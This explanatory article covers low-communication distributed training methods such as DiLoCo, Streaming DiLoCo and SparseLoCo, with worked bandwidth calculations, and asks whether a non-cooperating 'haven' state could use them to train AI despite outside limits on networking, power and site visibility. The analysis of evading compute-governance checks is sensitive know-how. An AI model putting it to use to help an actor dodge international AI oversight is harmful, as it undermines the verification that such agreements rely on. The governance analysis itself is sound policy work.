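# Low-communication distributed training as a way around limits on networking and power

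## Why training has needed fast links and large sites

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training one AI model on several groups of chips that sit far apart and exchange updates rarely, in compressed form, or both. The best known, DiLoCo, dates from 2023. Ordinary training instead uses thousands of chips at one site, which exchange data many times a second over links far faster than any internet connection. This is partly why companies have built enormous data centres, and much thinking about AI governance assumes that training needs them. If an advanced model can only be trained at a huge site with special wiring and a large power supply, a government that wants to stop a training run can look for the site and withhold resources it needs.

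An international AI agreement is hard to enforce against a haven, meaning a country that hosts training the agreement forbids, either because it never joined or because it is in breach. Inspectors cannot enter a haven without its permission. Other countries can still monitor it from outside and refuse to sell it goods. Whether that is enough depends on how much data the chips exchange during training, how often they exchange it, and over what kind of link.

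### One training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model used as an example below, has 671 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training produces, says a batch usually contains between one and ten million tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts each next token in the batch, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. A second calculation then runs backwards through the model and works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight. The software then shifts every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest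 version, the new weights are *w* − *ηg*, where *w* is the old weights, *g* is the gradient and *η* is the step size.

One chip would take years over this, so developers run several complete copies of the model, or replicas, at once. Each replica takes its own share of the batch and computes its own gradient. Before anyone updates anything, the replicas average their gradients:

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k*

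If the shares are equal, this average is the same gradient (up to rounding) that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch. All replicas then make the same update and stay identical. Splitting the batch therefore doesn't reduce the model's quality, but the next step can't start until every replica has received the gradient contributions of all the others, directly or indirectly, so one slow replica delays the rest.

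Engineers call the averaging operation an all-reduce. In the naive method, every chip sends its whole gradient to every other chip, so each of *p* chips sends *p* − 1 full copies. A ring requires each chip to send much less data. The chips form a circle and cut the gradient into *p* pieces. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After *p* − 1 rounds, each chip holds one finished piece, and another *p* − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to every chip. Avesani and colleagues give the traffic for each chip as 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the size of the gradient, which never exceeds twice the gradient, however many chips take part. For eight chips and a small model with a 256-megabyte gradient, each chip sends 448 megabytes with the ring and nearly 1.8 gigabytes with the naive method.

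The ring's weakness is that it needs many rounds, each with a fixed delay. Arranging the chips as a tree, with sums flowing up to a root and the result flowing back down, cuts the rounds to about 2 log₂ *p* for *p* chips, but it crowds traffic near the root. Rings are therefore better for large transfers, and trees for small, urgent ones. With either arrangement, each participant still has to move close to two gradients' worth of data at every update.

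### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, replicas of a model train side by side on different data. Each replica sends its gradient once per update, and the gradient is as large as the model. At 32 bits per number, the gradient of DeepSeek-V3 is about 2.7 terabytes.

Data parallelism alone is not enough to train a large model, because the model will not fit on one chip. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model (2025), written by engineers at Google DeepMind, counts ten bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and the optimiser's running records. At that rate, a chip with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the fast memory packaged with AI chips) can hold at most roughly 9 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. A single replica of a large model therefore has to occupy many chips.

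Pipeline parallelism divides the replica by depth, splitting its dozens of layers into consecutive runs, called stages, each held by a chip or group of chips. Each stage sends its outputs, called activations, forward to the next, and matching gradients travel back. In a worked example by Avesani and colleagues, a 12-layer model with 128 million parameters sends about 50 megabytes each way across every boundary between stages for each mini-batch, the portion of the batch that the hardware processes in one go. Traffic passes only between neighbouring stages, but later stages must wait for earlier ones to finish. Engineers split the mini-batch into smaller pieces to keep every stage busy, which changes the timing of the transfers but not their total volume.

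Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication within a layer across several chips, so none of them has a complete result until they combine their parts. A standard design needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For the same 12-layer model, that makes 48 all-reduces of about 50 megabytes each for every mini-batch, with one starting every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. The calculation has to stop and wait for each one. How To Scale Your Model puts the useful limit for most models at 8 to 16 chips, even with the very fast links inside a Google cluster. Beyond that, communication takes longer than the arithmetic.

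Large training runs combine all three kinds of parallelism. Developers use tensor parallelism among the chips with the fastest links, usually inside one server or rack, pipeline parallelism between nearby machines, and data parallelism to connect full copies of the model across the building. Data parallelism sends a lot of data but does so infrequently, and it can send much of it while the chips are still computing, so it is the obvious candidate for use over long distances.

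### From the rack to the public internet

The fastest links are the scale-up network inside a server or rack. In the current Rubin generation from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, a rack holds 72 processors, and each can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others, counting both directions together. That is twice the figure for the Blackwell generation before it and four times that of Hopper, the generation of the H100 chip. (The company still marks the specifications as preliminary.)

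Switches connect the racks to one another, forming the scale-out network. NVIDIA provides 1.6 terabits a second of this bandwidth for each Rubin processor. That is 0.2 terabytes a second, counted in one direction only, as is conventional for network speeds. Counted the same way, each processor's bandwidth within the rack is nine times as high. The preceding Blackwell Ultra racks had 800 gigabits a second per processor, according to the comparison in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, so both layers have doubled in speed and the ratio between them has stayed the same.

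An owner can raise the capacity of a fibre link between sites by lighting more strands or putting better equipment at the ends, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point to the large stock of unused "dark fibre" already in the ground in the United States. But spending cannot remove the delay that comes with distance. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) quotes Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, on the two sources of delay: every connection along the route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and light in glass moves at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Over 1,000 kilometres, the light's travel time alone is 5 milliseconds each way. That would make tensor parallelism impractical. The 12-layer model above needs about 108 milliseconds of computing per mini-batch, and its 48 exchanges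 would add at least 240 milliseconds of waiting, even on a line of unlimited capacity. The same delay would barely slow data parallelism, which incurs it only a handful of times per update.

The public internet is the slowest of these links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second as a typical household upload speed. The table shows how long one copy of DeepSeek-V3's 2.7-terabyte gradient would take to send over a single link of each kind. The fibre line is a hypothetical example.

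| Link | Speed in one direction | Time for 2.7 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a Rubin rack, per processor | 1.8 terabytes a second | 1.5 seconds |
| Between Rubin racks, per processor | 0.2 terabytes a second | 13 seconds |
| Dedicated fibre, assumed 100 gigabits a second | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 3.6 minutes |
| Home internet upload | 7.5 megabytes a second | 4 days |

The table understates the disadvantage of slow links. Inside a data centre, the chips divide the gradient among themselves and send their parts at the same time, so the real exchange takes a small fraction of the 13 seconds. A single link between two sites has to carry the whole gradient.

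Epoch AI follows the arithmetic through to a complete training run. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At each one, a participant uploads its gradient and downloads the average, so the data crosses the link twice:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

At 8 days per update, a run of 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for the network. A household connection could finish an exchange in ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

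The 5,000-year figure is a little misleading for a haven because it assumes a home connection, and no government would train over home broadband. On the 100-gigabit line in the table, each update would need about seven minutes of communication, and the whole run about three years. That is still far too slow for a developer in a hurry, but more fibre or 16-bit gradients would reduce the time further.

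Chip utilisation depends on the ratio of computing time to waiting time. In a simple example from Kryś and colleagues, chips that take 4 seconds to process a batch and 1 second to synchronise waste a fifth of their time. If the replicas synchronise over the internet instead, and this takes 60 seconds, the chips compute for 4 seconds out of every 64 and utilisation falls to 6.25%.

How To Scale Your Model derives a more general rule. Computing time grows with the number of tokens a chip processes before each update, but the time needed to exchange gradients does not depend on the number of tokens. Chips therefore stay busy only if each processes enough tokens between exchanges, and the minimum is the chip's computing speed divided by the speed of its link. For Google's TPU v5p, an older chip, the minimum is between 850 and 2,550 tokens per chip inside a cluster, depending on how many of its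 links the exchange can use. Between clusters, over ordinary data-centre networking, each cluster needs about 71,000 tokens, which is easy for a cluster of thousands of chips. By the same rule, a single v5p on a 60-megabit line would need about 60 million tokens, practically the whole of DeepSeek-V3's batch. Developers cannot keep enlarging the batch to compensate for slow links, because very large batches bring diminishing returns and sometimes make training unstable. The remaining options are to send less data or to send it less often.

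### What outsiders hope to control in a haven

Concentrated training gives the countries around a haven three things to work with.

Outsiders might deny a haven network equipment. If training needs extraordinary links, a country with plenty of chips but poor networking could not combine them into one large run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that argues for an international halt to the development of powerful AI. Its *Summary* of mechanisms for verifying AI agreements (2026) notes that large-scale training needs high bandwidth among clusters of chips, so enforced limits on bandwidth would be one way to limit training. MIRI has in mind countries that have signed an agreement and accept some checking. A haven accepts none, so outsiders would have to limit its bandwidth by refusing to sell it network equipment.

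They might also obstruct its power supply. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues wrote that the largest training runs used well over 100 megawatts, the consumption of around 80,000 households, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer compares 5 gigawatts to the needs of New York City, and reports that even the United States would struggle to supply that much at one location. A smaller country would presumably find it harder, and might need foreign equipment or fuel to do it.

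Outsiders might also see the site, since one that large is difficult to hide both during construction and once it is running. Epoch AI says computing power is easy to track when it sits in a few massive data centres, or in a larger number of big ones on a dedicated fibre network. Visibility differs from the other two because spotting a site does not stop anything by itself, but outsiders can hardly aim sanctions or diplomacy at a training run they do not know about.

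All of this assumes that the haven has to build the large, well-connected site. MIRI concedes that monitoring large data centres gives would-be cheaters a reason to spread a run across many smaller ones. The 5,000-year calculation suggests that such a run would be far too slow, but it covers only runs that average full gradients after every batch.

### Distributed or decentralised?

Kryś and colleagues usefully distinguish distributed training, in which one party coordinates a run across physically distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computers and no central party coordinates the work. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in the first way, using several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors on different continents trained over the internet, as an example of the second, though they add that no project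 is fully decentralised yet. Epoch AI and Transformer use "decentralized" for either arrangement.

A state haven would use distributed training. It would own the chips or direct the companies that own them, and it could choose the sites, standardise the hardware and lay or lease lines between them. Epoch AI lists three extra difficulties of training over the internet: low bandwidth, a changing mix of machines, and having to trust strangers to do their share honestly. A government running its own data centres would largely avoid the last two, but it would still have a milder bandwidth problem.

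The policy worries also differ. Kryś and colleagues fear that a truly decentralised network would leave nobody to hold to account and no obvious place to intervene. A haven's government is clearly the responsible party, but it is refusing to cooperate. The algorithms are the same in both cases, though. A volunteer project that trains a good model over household connections has solved a harder networking problem than a haven would face, usually with far fewer chips.

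## How DiLoCo reduces communication

DiLoCo works over slow links mainly by sending data less often. Each replica trains alone for many steps, then the replicas combine their changes and resume training from the same weights. Later versions also shrink each message. Both ideas are older than DiLoCo, but earlier researchers had mostly tried them on smaller models or with only a few steps between exchanges.

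### From phones to data centres

The procedure began as a way to train on private data. People's phones hold text and photos that would be useful for training, but copying everything to a data centre would create a privacy risk and a lot of traffic. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google left the data on the phones. Each phone trained its own copy of the model for a while, and a server averaged the results into a new shared model. They called this approach federated learning, and the averaging method is usually called federated averaging. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised training.

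Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed the same kind of procedure as a way to handle slow networks in large-scale training. In local SGD, each machine makes many updates by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simple update *w* − *ηg* described earlier, before the machines average their weights. Stich proved that for convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl with one lowest point, local SGD learns as much from each gradient as ordinary training does. It can do this while reducing the number of communication rounds by a factor of up to the square root of the total number of steps, or about 485 for a run of 235,000 steps, the length of DeepSeek-V3's. But the error surface of a neural network is not a single bowl, so the proof does not guarantee these results for language models.

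Early results with larger networks were discouraging. A 2021 study of image classifiers found that local SGD lost quality with 16 or more replicas, and most researchers kept the gap between exchanges to 20 steps or fewer. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, raised the gap to 500 steps for language models of 60 to 400 million parameters. It used AdamW for the steps inside each replica and Nesterov momentum to combine the replicas. This two-level design came from FedOpt, a general framework for federated learning. An earlier method, FedMom, had also used Nesterov momentum to combine replicas, but only with two replicas of a very small network that synchronised every 20 steps.

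DiLoCo also differs from federated learning in that each replica keeps its inner optimiser state from one round to the next. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, identify this as the important difference from FedOpt. The inner optimiser is AdamW, the standard choice for language models. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. A phone in a federated system may take part in only one round, so it has little use for saved averages. DiLoCo's replicas normally take part in every round and would have to rebuild the averages each time if they discarded them. Replicas don't need to send these averages over the network. When Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them as well, the amount of data to send tripled,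 with no significant improvement.

Other researchers have applied the federated approach to pre-training, the long first phase of training in which a language model learns from general text. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) describes a system in which a central aggregator checks which nodes are available, picks some for the next round and sends them the current model. Nodes can connect and disconnect at any time, and each streams its training text from its own source. *Photon* (2024), by a team from Flower Labs and the University of Cambridge, reports training models of up to 7 billion parameters in this way. The software switches between local SGD and methods that need more communication, depending on how good a participant's connection is. The team claims lower perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token) than centralised training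 achieved. The developers were evaluating their own system, but their results suggest that federated methods work for models much larger than those in the original DiLoCo experiments.

### The algorithm step by step

A DiLoCo run repeats the same round many times. With *M* replicas and *H* inner steps per round, it goes as follows.

1. Every replica starts with the same weights, *w*.
2. Each replica *m* takes *H* inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It ends with its own weights, *w*ₘ.
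3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with: Δₘ = *w* − *w*ₘ.
4. The replicas average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / *M*.
5. An outer optimiser treats the average, called the outer gradient, as if it were an ordinary gradient. It updates a momentum buffer *b*, which starts at zero, and then the shared weights:

*b* ← *μb* + Δ

*w* ← *w* − *η*(Δ + *μb*)

Here *η* is the outer learning rate and *μ* sets how much of the past movement carries over. Douillard and colleagues settled on *η* = 0.7 and *μ* = 0.9. *SNOO* (2025), a paper on why this outer step works well, uses the same form of the update.

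Only step 4 needs the long-distance link. The message is as large as an ordinary gradient, but a replica sends it only once every *H* training steps. During step 2, the chips in a replica can still use all the forms of parallelism described earlier, over their own fast links.

The outer gradient is a gradient only by analogy. It measures how a replica's parameters changed over hundreds of steps, each taken from a slightly different point, and Charles and colleagues note that in general it isn't the gradient of any function. With *H* = 1 and plain SGD at both levels, the procedure is equivalent to ordinary data parallelism. With larger values of *H* it is a different training method, so whether it produces a good model has to be tested experimentally.

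In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued with eight replicas for another 64,000. The replicas synchronised every 500 steps, or 128 times in total. The final perplexity was 15.02, where lower is better. Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with a batch eight times as large, reached 15.30 and exchanged gradients at every step. A single replica that used the same compute to make eight times as many updates reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Later experiments have shown that quality suffers as developers add replicas or lengthen *H*, the number of steps between synchronisations.

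In experiments with unreliable communication, a replica whose message was lost continued training from its own weights until the next round. Even when half of all messages were lost and each replica trained on a different kind of text, perplexity was only 2.1% higher than with perfect communication.

### Why plain averaging does worse

The obvious way to combine replicas is to average their weights. It is a special case of the outer step, with a learning rate of 1 and no momentum:

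*w* − Δ = *w* − [(*w* − *w*₁) + … + (*w* − *w*_M)] / *M* = (*w*₁ + … + *w*_M) / *M*

Simply averaging the replicas' weights is called federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, tuning the learning rate for each. Nesterov momentum did best, while plain averaging and Adam did poorly, and Adam was also unstable. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured the effect of outer momentum on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and *H* = 15. The final loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) was 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. Ordinary training reached 2.69, so removing the momentum more than doubled the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training.

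Momentum speeds up movement in directions that the replicas share round after round. Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. In DiLoCo's first round, the difference counts once directly and 0.9 times through the momentum buffer, so the weight moves by 0.7 × 1.9 × 0.08, or about 0.106. If the average difference stayed at 0.08 every round, the step would grow towards 0.56, seven times the average. If the difference kept its size but switched sign every round, the steps would stay close to 0.08 and cancel out.

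Averaging probably needs this help because it shortens the outer steps. Replicas that see different data move in partly different directions, and the differences cancel when averaged. When Douillard and colleagues gave each replica a different kind of text, the length of the averaged outer gradient fell with the square root of the number of replicas, as expected if their movements were largely unrelated. A run with only 128 outer steps would make too little progress if they were all short.

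This can't be the whole explanation, though. Charles and colleagues ran DiLoCo with a single replica, so there was nothing to average and no communication to save, and it still reached a loss 0.1% to 0.4% lower than ordinary training at every model size they tried. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) says there was no known explanation of how Nesterov momentum helps. The paper does prove that, with a simpler inner optimiser, momentum in the outer step reduces the harm from replicas drifting apart when they communicate rarely. That fits the experiments, but the proof doesn't cover DiLoCo as people run it, with AdamW inside each replica.

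### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, each replica trains for hundreds of steps without communicating, then sends an update for the whole model at once. Its chips sit idle until the average comes back, so the link has to be fast even if it is busy for only a few minutes every few hours. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) introduces three changes to address this.

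The replicas now synchronise the model in fragments of three layers, each on its own schedule. With two fragments and *H* = 100, for example, they might synchronise one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes through 100 inner steps between exchanges, so total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic falls because each message is smaller. In a 24-layer model, the largest burst is an eighth of the size it would be if the replicas synchronised the whole model at once.

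Chips also keep working while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends off its outer gradient for the fragment and carries on training. When the average arrives, *τ* steps later, the replica applies the outer step to the old shared version of the fragment and blends the result with its own, newer version:

new fragment = *α* × local version + (1 − *α*) × shared version

With *α* = 0.5, the replica's local parameters and the synchronised ones count equally. With *α* = 0, the replica discards the local updates it made to that fragment during the transfer. For a model of 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The team recommends a delay of at most five steps, because simulations of a much larger model showed little gain in chip utilisation from longer delays.

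Overlapping does not work as well without fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it this way on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after checking the details with the Streaming DiLoCo researchers. With a five-step delay, training broke down after about 900 steps at *H* = 100, and after about 500 steps at *H* = 30 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. Apparently a model can tolerate a stale update to a few layers much more easily than a stale update to all of them at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) keeps the fragments but has a central synchroniser combine them, so that replicas no longer wait for one another.

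The last change reduces both the total traffic and the size of each burst. Before sending its outer gradient, a replica rounds each number to four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. This allows eight magnitudes, each a power of two. The receiver adds the numbers at 32-bit precision so that rounding errors don't build up in the sum. The team found no loss of quality, even in models with billions of parameters.

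When training a model of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 for ordinary training, and both reached a loss of 2.45. Synchronising every 100 steps cut the data by a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits cut it by another factor of 4. The team estimates that on a link of 1 gigabit a second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run less than 9. However, most of these experiments used only two replicas, the easiest case for DiLoCo.

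Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. Douillard and colleagues simulated training models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and found that Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips busy 95% of the time with 1 to 5 gigabits per second at all three sizes. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively. Larger models have more data to send, but in these simulations each step's computation also took longer, which left more time to send it.

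DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary training. Ordinary training stores three sets of numbers, the weights and AdamW's two running averages, while DiLoCo also stores the last shared weights and the momentum buffer. The streaming version needs these extra two sets in HBM only for the fragment it is synchronising, and can keep the rest in the server's ordinary memory. For a model of 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues estimate the extra HBM use at about 2%.

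### Compressing the updates

Replicas can compress their updates by quantisation, which rounds the numbers to fewer bits, or by sparsification, which leaves most of them out. In the usual version of sparsification, called top-*k*, each replica sends only the *k* largest entries of its update and treats the rest as zero.

Sparsification loses information, and at first it seemed to work poorly with DiLoCo. When Douillard and colleagues tested compression methods for Streaming DiLoCo, cutting the precision to four bits did no harm, but setting entries to zero made the model significantly worse. The standard remedy is error feedback, in which the replica saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update. But Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo with top-*k* still did badly at high compression, even with error feedback. They suspect that outer momentum keeps pushing the model along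 the few large entries that were sent, which then outweigh everything else.

Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and lets error feedback do its job. Each replica keeps a buffer *e*ₘ of unsent changes. After its *H* inner steps it computes

*e*ₘ ← *βe*ₘ + Δₘ

*s*ₘ = *Q*(top-*k*(*e*ₘ))

*e*ₘ ← *e*ₘ − *s*ₘ

where *Q* is the quantisation and *s*ₘ is the message. The replicas average their messages and subtract the result, times a learning rate, from the shared weights. The factor *β*, set to 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly.

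The first of these equations is the same as the one for the momentum buffer. An entry that is too small to send stays in the buffer and builds up. If a weight's change is 0.01 in every round, its entry in the buffer climbs towards 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2, twenty times the original, and probably becomes large enough to send at some point. Small but persistent changes therefore reach the shared model in amplified form, much as they would with momentum.

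Sarfi and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They gave each replica of a DiLoCo run its own momentum buffer and deleted the largest 25% of entries after every round, which mimics what top-*k* does to the leftovers. The loss was 2.761, against 2.760 for normal DiLoCo and 2.868 with no outer momentum. Momentum evidently keeps nearly all of its benefit even when the largest entries in the buffers are repeatedly deleted.

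SparseLoCo also quantises the entries it keeps to two bits. It divides the range of values into four bins and sends only each entry's bin number, plus a short table of each bin's average value. Using two bits worked as well as using 32, but using one bit ruined the model.

The table shows results for a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. DeMo, a method from Nous Research, compresses the gradient but sends it at every step. The percentages are the share of entries each replica sends, and the total is the message size times the number of exchanges.

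| Method | Message | Exchanges | Total per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit, *H* = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12%, *H* = 15 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78%, *H* = 15 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training when it sent 3.12% of the entries, communicating about a 900th as much data. The choice of entries mattered a great deal. Sending a random 3.12% instead gave a loss of 2.98.

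Most of a SparseLoCo message identifies which weights the transmitted values belong to. Each value takes 2 bits, while its position within a block of 4,096 weights takes 12 bits if written out directly. A more compact encoding reduces the position to 8.9 bits when the replica sends 32 values per block, or 0.78%. Each block then takes 32 × (2 + 8.9), or about 349 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for a full 16-bit update, a compression of about 188-fold. When the replica sends 3.12% of the values, the compression is about 60-fold. Both ratios would be twice as high relative to a full 32-bit update.

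The heaviest compression doesn't work well with long gaps between exchanges. After more inner steps, the useful changes are spread over more of the weights, so a replica needs to send a larger share of the changes. At *H* = 50, SparseLoCo sending 0.78% of the entries had a loss of 2.97, compared with DiLoCo's 2.81, and it needed to send at least 6.25% to do better than DiLoCo. Sarfi and one of his three co-authors work at Covenant AI, a company that builds on the method. The team's controlled comparisons stop at 2 billion parameters, but *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained with SparseLoCo over ordinary internet connections.

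SparseLoCo also works with streaming. On a 1-billion-parameter model, sending three fragments in turn cut the largest burst of data from 35 to 12 megabytes and left the loss unchanged.

### How much bandwidth a replica needs

The savings multiply, which makes the average bandwidth easy to calculate. A full update has one number per parameter, so its size in bits is the number of parameters times the bits per number. Compression divides that size. The replica sends one such update every *H* steps, and the time between updates is *H* times the length of a step. In each direction, then,

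average bandwidth = (parameters × bits) / (compression × *H* × step time)

For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, an uncompressed update is 1.12 trillion bits. If an inner step takes 40 seconds, sending an update at every step requires 1.12 trillion / 40, or 28 gigabits a second. With *H* = 30 and 150-fold compression, this falls to 28 gigabits / (30 × 150), or about 6 megabits a second.

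| Method | *H* | Compression | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | none | 28 gigabits a second |
| DiLoCo | 30 | none | 930 megabits a second |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 30 | 4-fold | 230 megabits a second |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 30 | 60-fold | 16 megabits a second |
| Heavier sparsification | 30 | 150-fold | 6 megabits a second |

The last row is about a tenth of Epoch AI's 60 megabits a second for a household upload. The same settings would also transform its 5,000-year example. Over that household line, DeepSeek-V3's run would need about 7,800 exchanges of 40 minutes each, or roughly seven months of communication in total. (No household could hold a replica of DeepSeek-V3, of course.)

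The formula assumes that a central server averages the replicas' messages, so it counts one upload and one download per round. Averaging them around a ring of many replicas would nearly double the traffic in each direction. Sparse messages are hard to add up as they pass around the ring because each replica picks different entries, so in the simplest arrangement each replica downloads every other replica's message. With 20 replicas, the download rate in the last row rises to 19 × 6, or about 120 megabits a second, while the upload rate stays at 6. Sarfi and colleagues measured a similar imbalance in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 participants, who exchanged files through a commercial cloud storage service. An exchange took 70 seconds on average, and the machine they monitored never used more than 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads.

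Shorter steps require more bandwidth. A node with ten times as many chips might finish the same step in 4 seconds, and would then need ten times the bandwidth. That is 60 megabits a second, which is still trivial for a data centre. A haven with a few large sites would need faster links than a volunteer network with many small ones, unless it also enlarged the batch.

A line sized for the average traffic is enough only if the traffic is steady. In the 6-megabit example, each replica sends nearly a gigabyte every 20 minutes. If it paused training to send this over a 60-megabit line, the upload alone would take about two minutes. Streaming spreads the load by sending the message in fragments. With six fragments that each take five steps to arrive, one transfer would always be under way, and the line could in theory run at a constant 6 megabits a second.

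Delay hardly matters in DiLoCo. Light in fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the world. Even if every hop were that long, a ring of 20 replicas, which needs 38 rounds of messages for each exchange, would lose less than 4 seconds in every 20 minutes. Ordinary data parallelism would lose the same time at each 40-second step, almost a tenth of its time. The model of training time that Charles and colleagues use counts both the delay and the transfer over the long link once every *H* steps. Their rule of thumb, derived from this model, is that the long link accounts for no more than half of all communication time as long as *H* is at least the ratio between the speeds of the fast and slow networks. With 400 gigabits a second inside a site and 10 between sites, *H* must be at least 40. Overlapping communication with computation removes most of the remaining wait, since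 a message can then take a whole step or more to arrive without holding up training.

None of this relaxes the demands inside a node, where tensor parallelism still needs the links of a single server or rack.

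## Asynchronous training, models split across nodes, and reinforcement learning

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between nodes, but its replicas all synchronise at the same time, so the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. Every node also has to hold a complete copy of the model. DiLoCo was designed for pre-training, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Researchers have developed methods to address each of these three limitations. The work on reinforcement learning probably matters most to a haven, because most of that stage needs very little communication.

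### Slow and failing nodes

In ordinary DiLoCo, a site that loses power can halt all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this dependence by letting each replica, called a learner, train at its own speed and send its updates only to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

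After each training step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. The model has 24 fragments of roughly equal size, and the synchroniser updates one per step, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. Before each update, the synchroniser needs reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. It then collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, combines the copies, takes DiLoCo's outer step and sends out the result. The learners keep training in the meantime, and each overwrites its copy of the fragment when the new version arrives.

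With a quorum of one, the synchroniser could go ahead with a single learner's work and ignore the rest. To prevent this, it uses any spare time to wait for more learners. If a fragment may take two steps to come back, the spare time is

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

With 5-second steps, 1 second to reach the quorum and 3 seconds to synchronise, the slack is 6 seconds. The synchroniser can use most of that time as a grace window, in which it waits without delaying training.

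Some learners will have done more work than others, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each and another has taken 12 such steps. Their weights are 24 million and 12 million. A third learner has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps of half a million tokens each. It has processed as many tokens as the second learner, but its weight is only 6 million, because the team considers an update better when the same tokens are spread over fewer, larger steps.

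The team also changed how the synchroniser averages the learners' updates, to stop the outer steps from shrinking as learners are added. The new method averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the results. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the word embeddings raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7% to 54.5%, and on image benchmarks from 28.2% to 33.6%.

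The team simulated failures to estimate how well the design copes with them. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average and that regrouping the surviving chips takes tens of seconds. At that rate, a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have a failure every 13 seconds on average. The table shows goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. When a chip fails, an elastic learner drops the group of chips that contains it, pauses to regroup, and continues with the rest.

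| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic learner | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Goodput improves because each failure interrupts only one learner. In the largest cluster, sixteen learners with 150,000 chips each achieve 86% goodput, close to the 88% of a single elastic learner that size.

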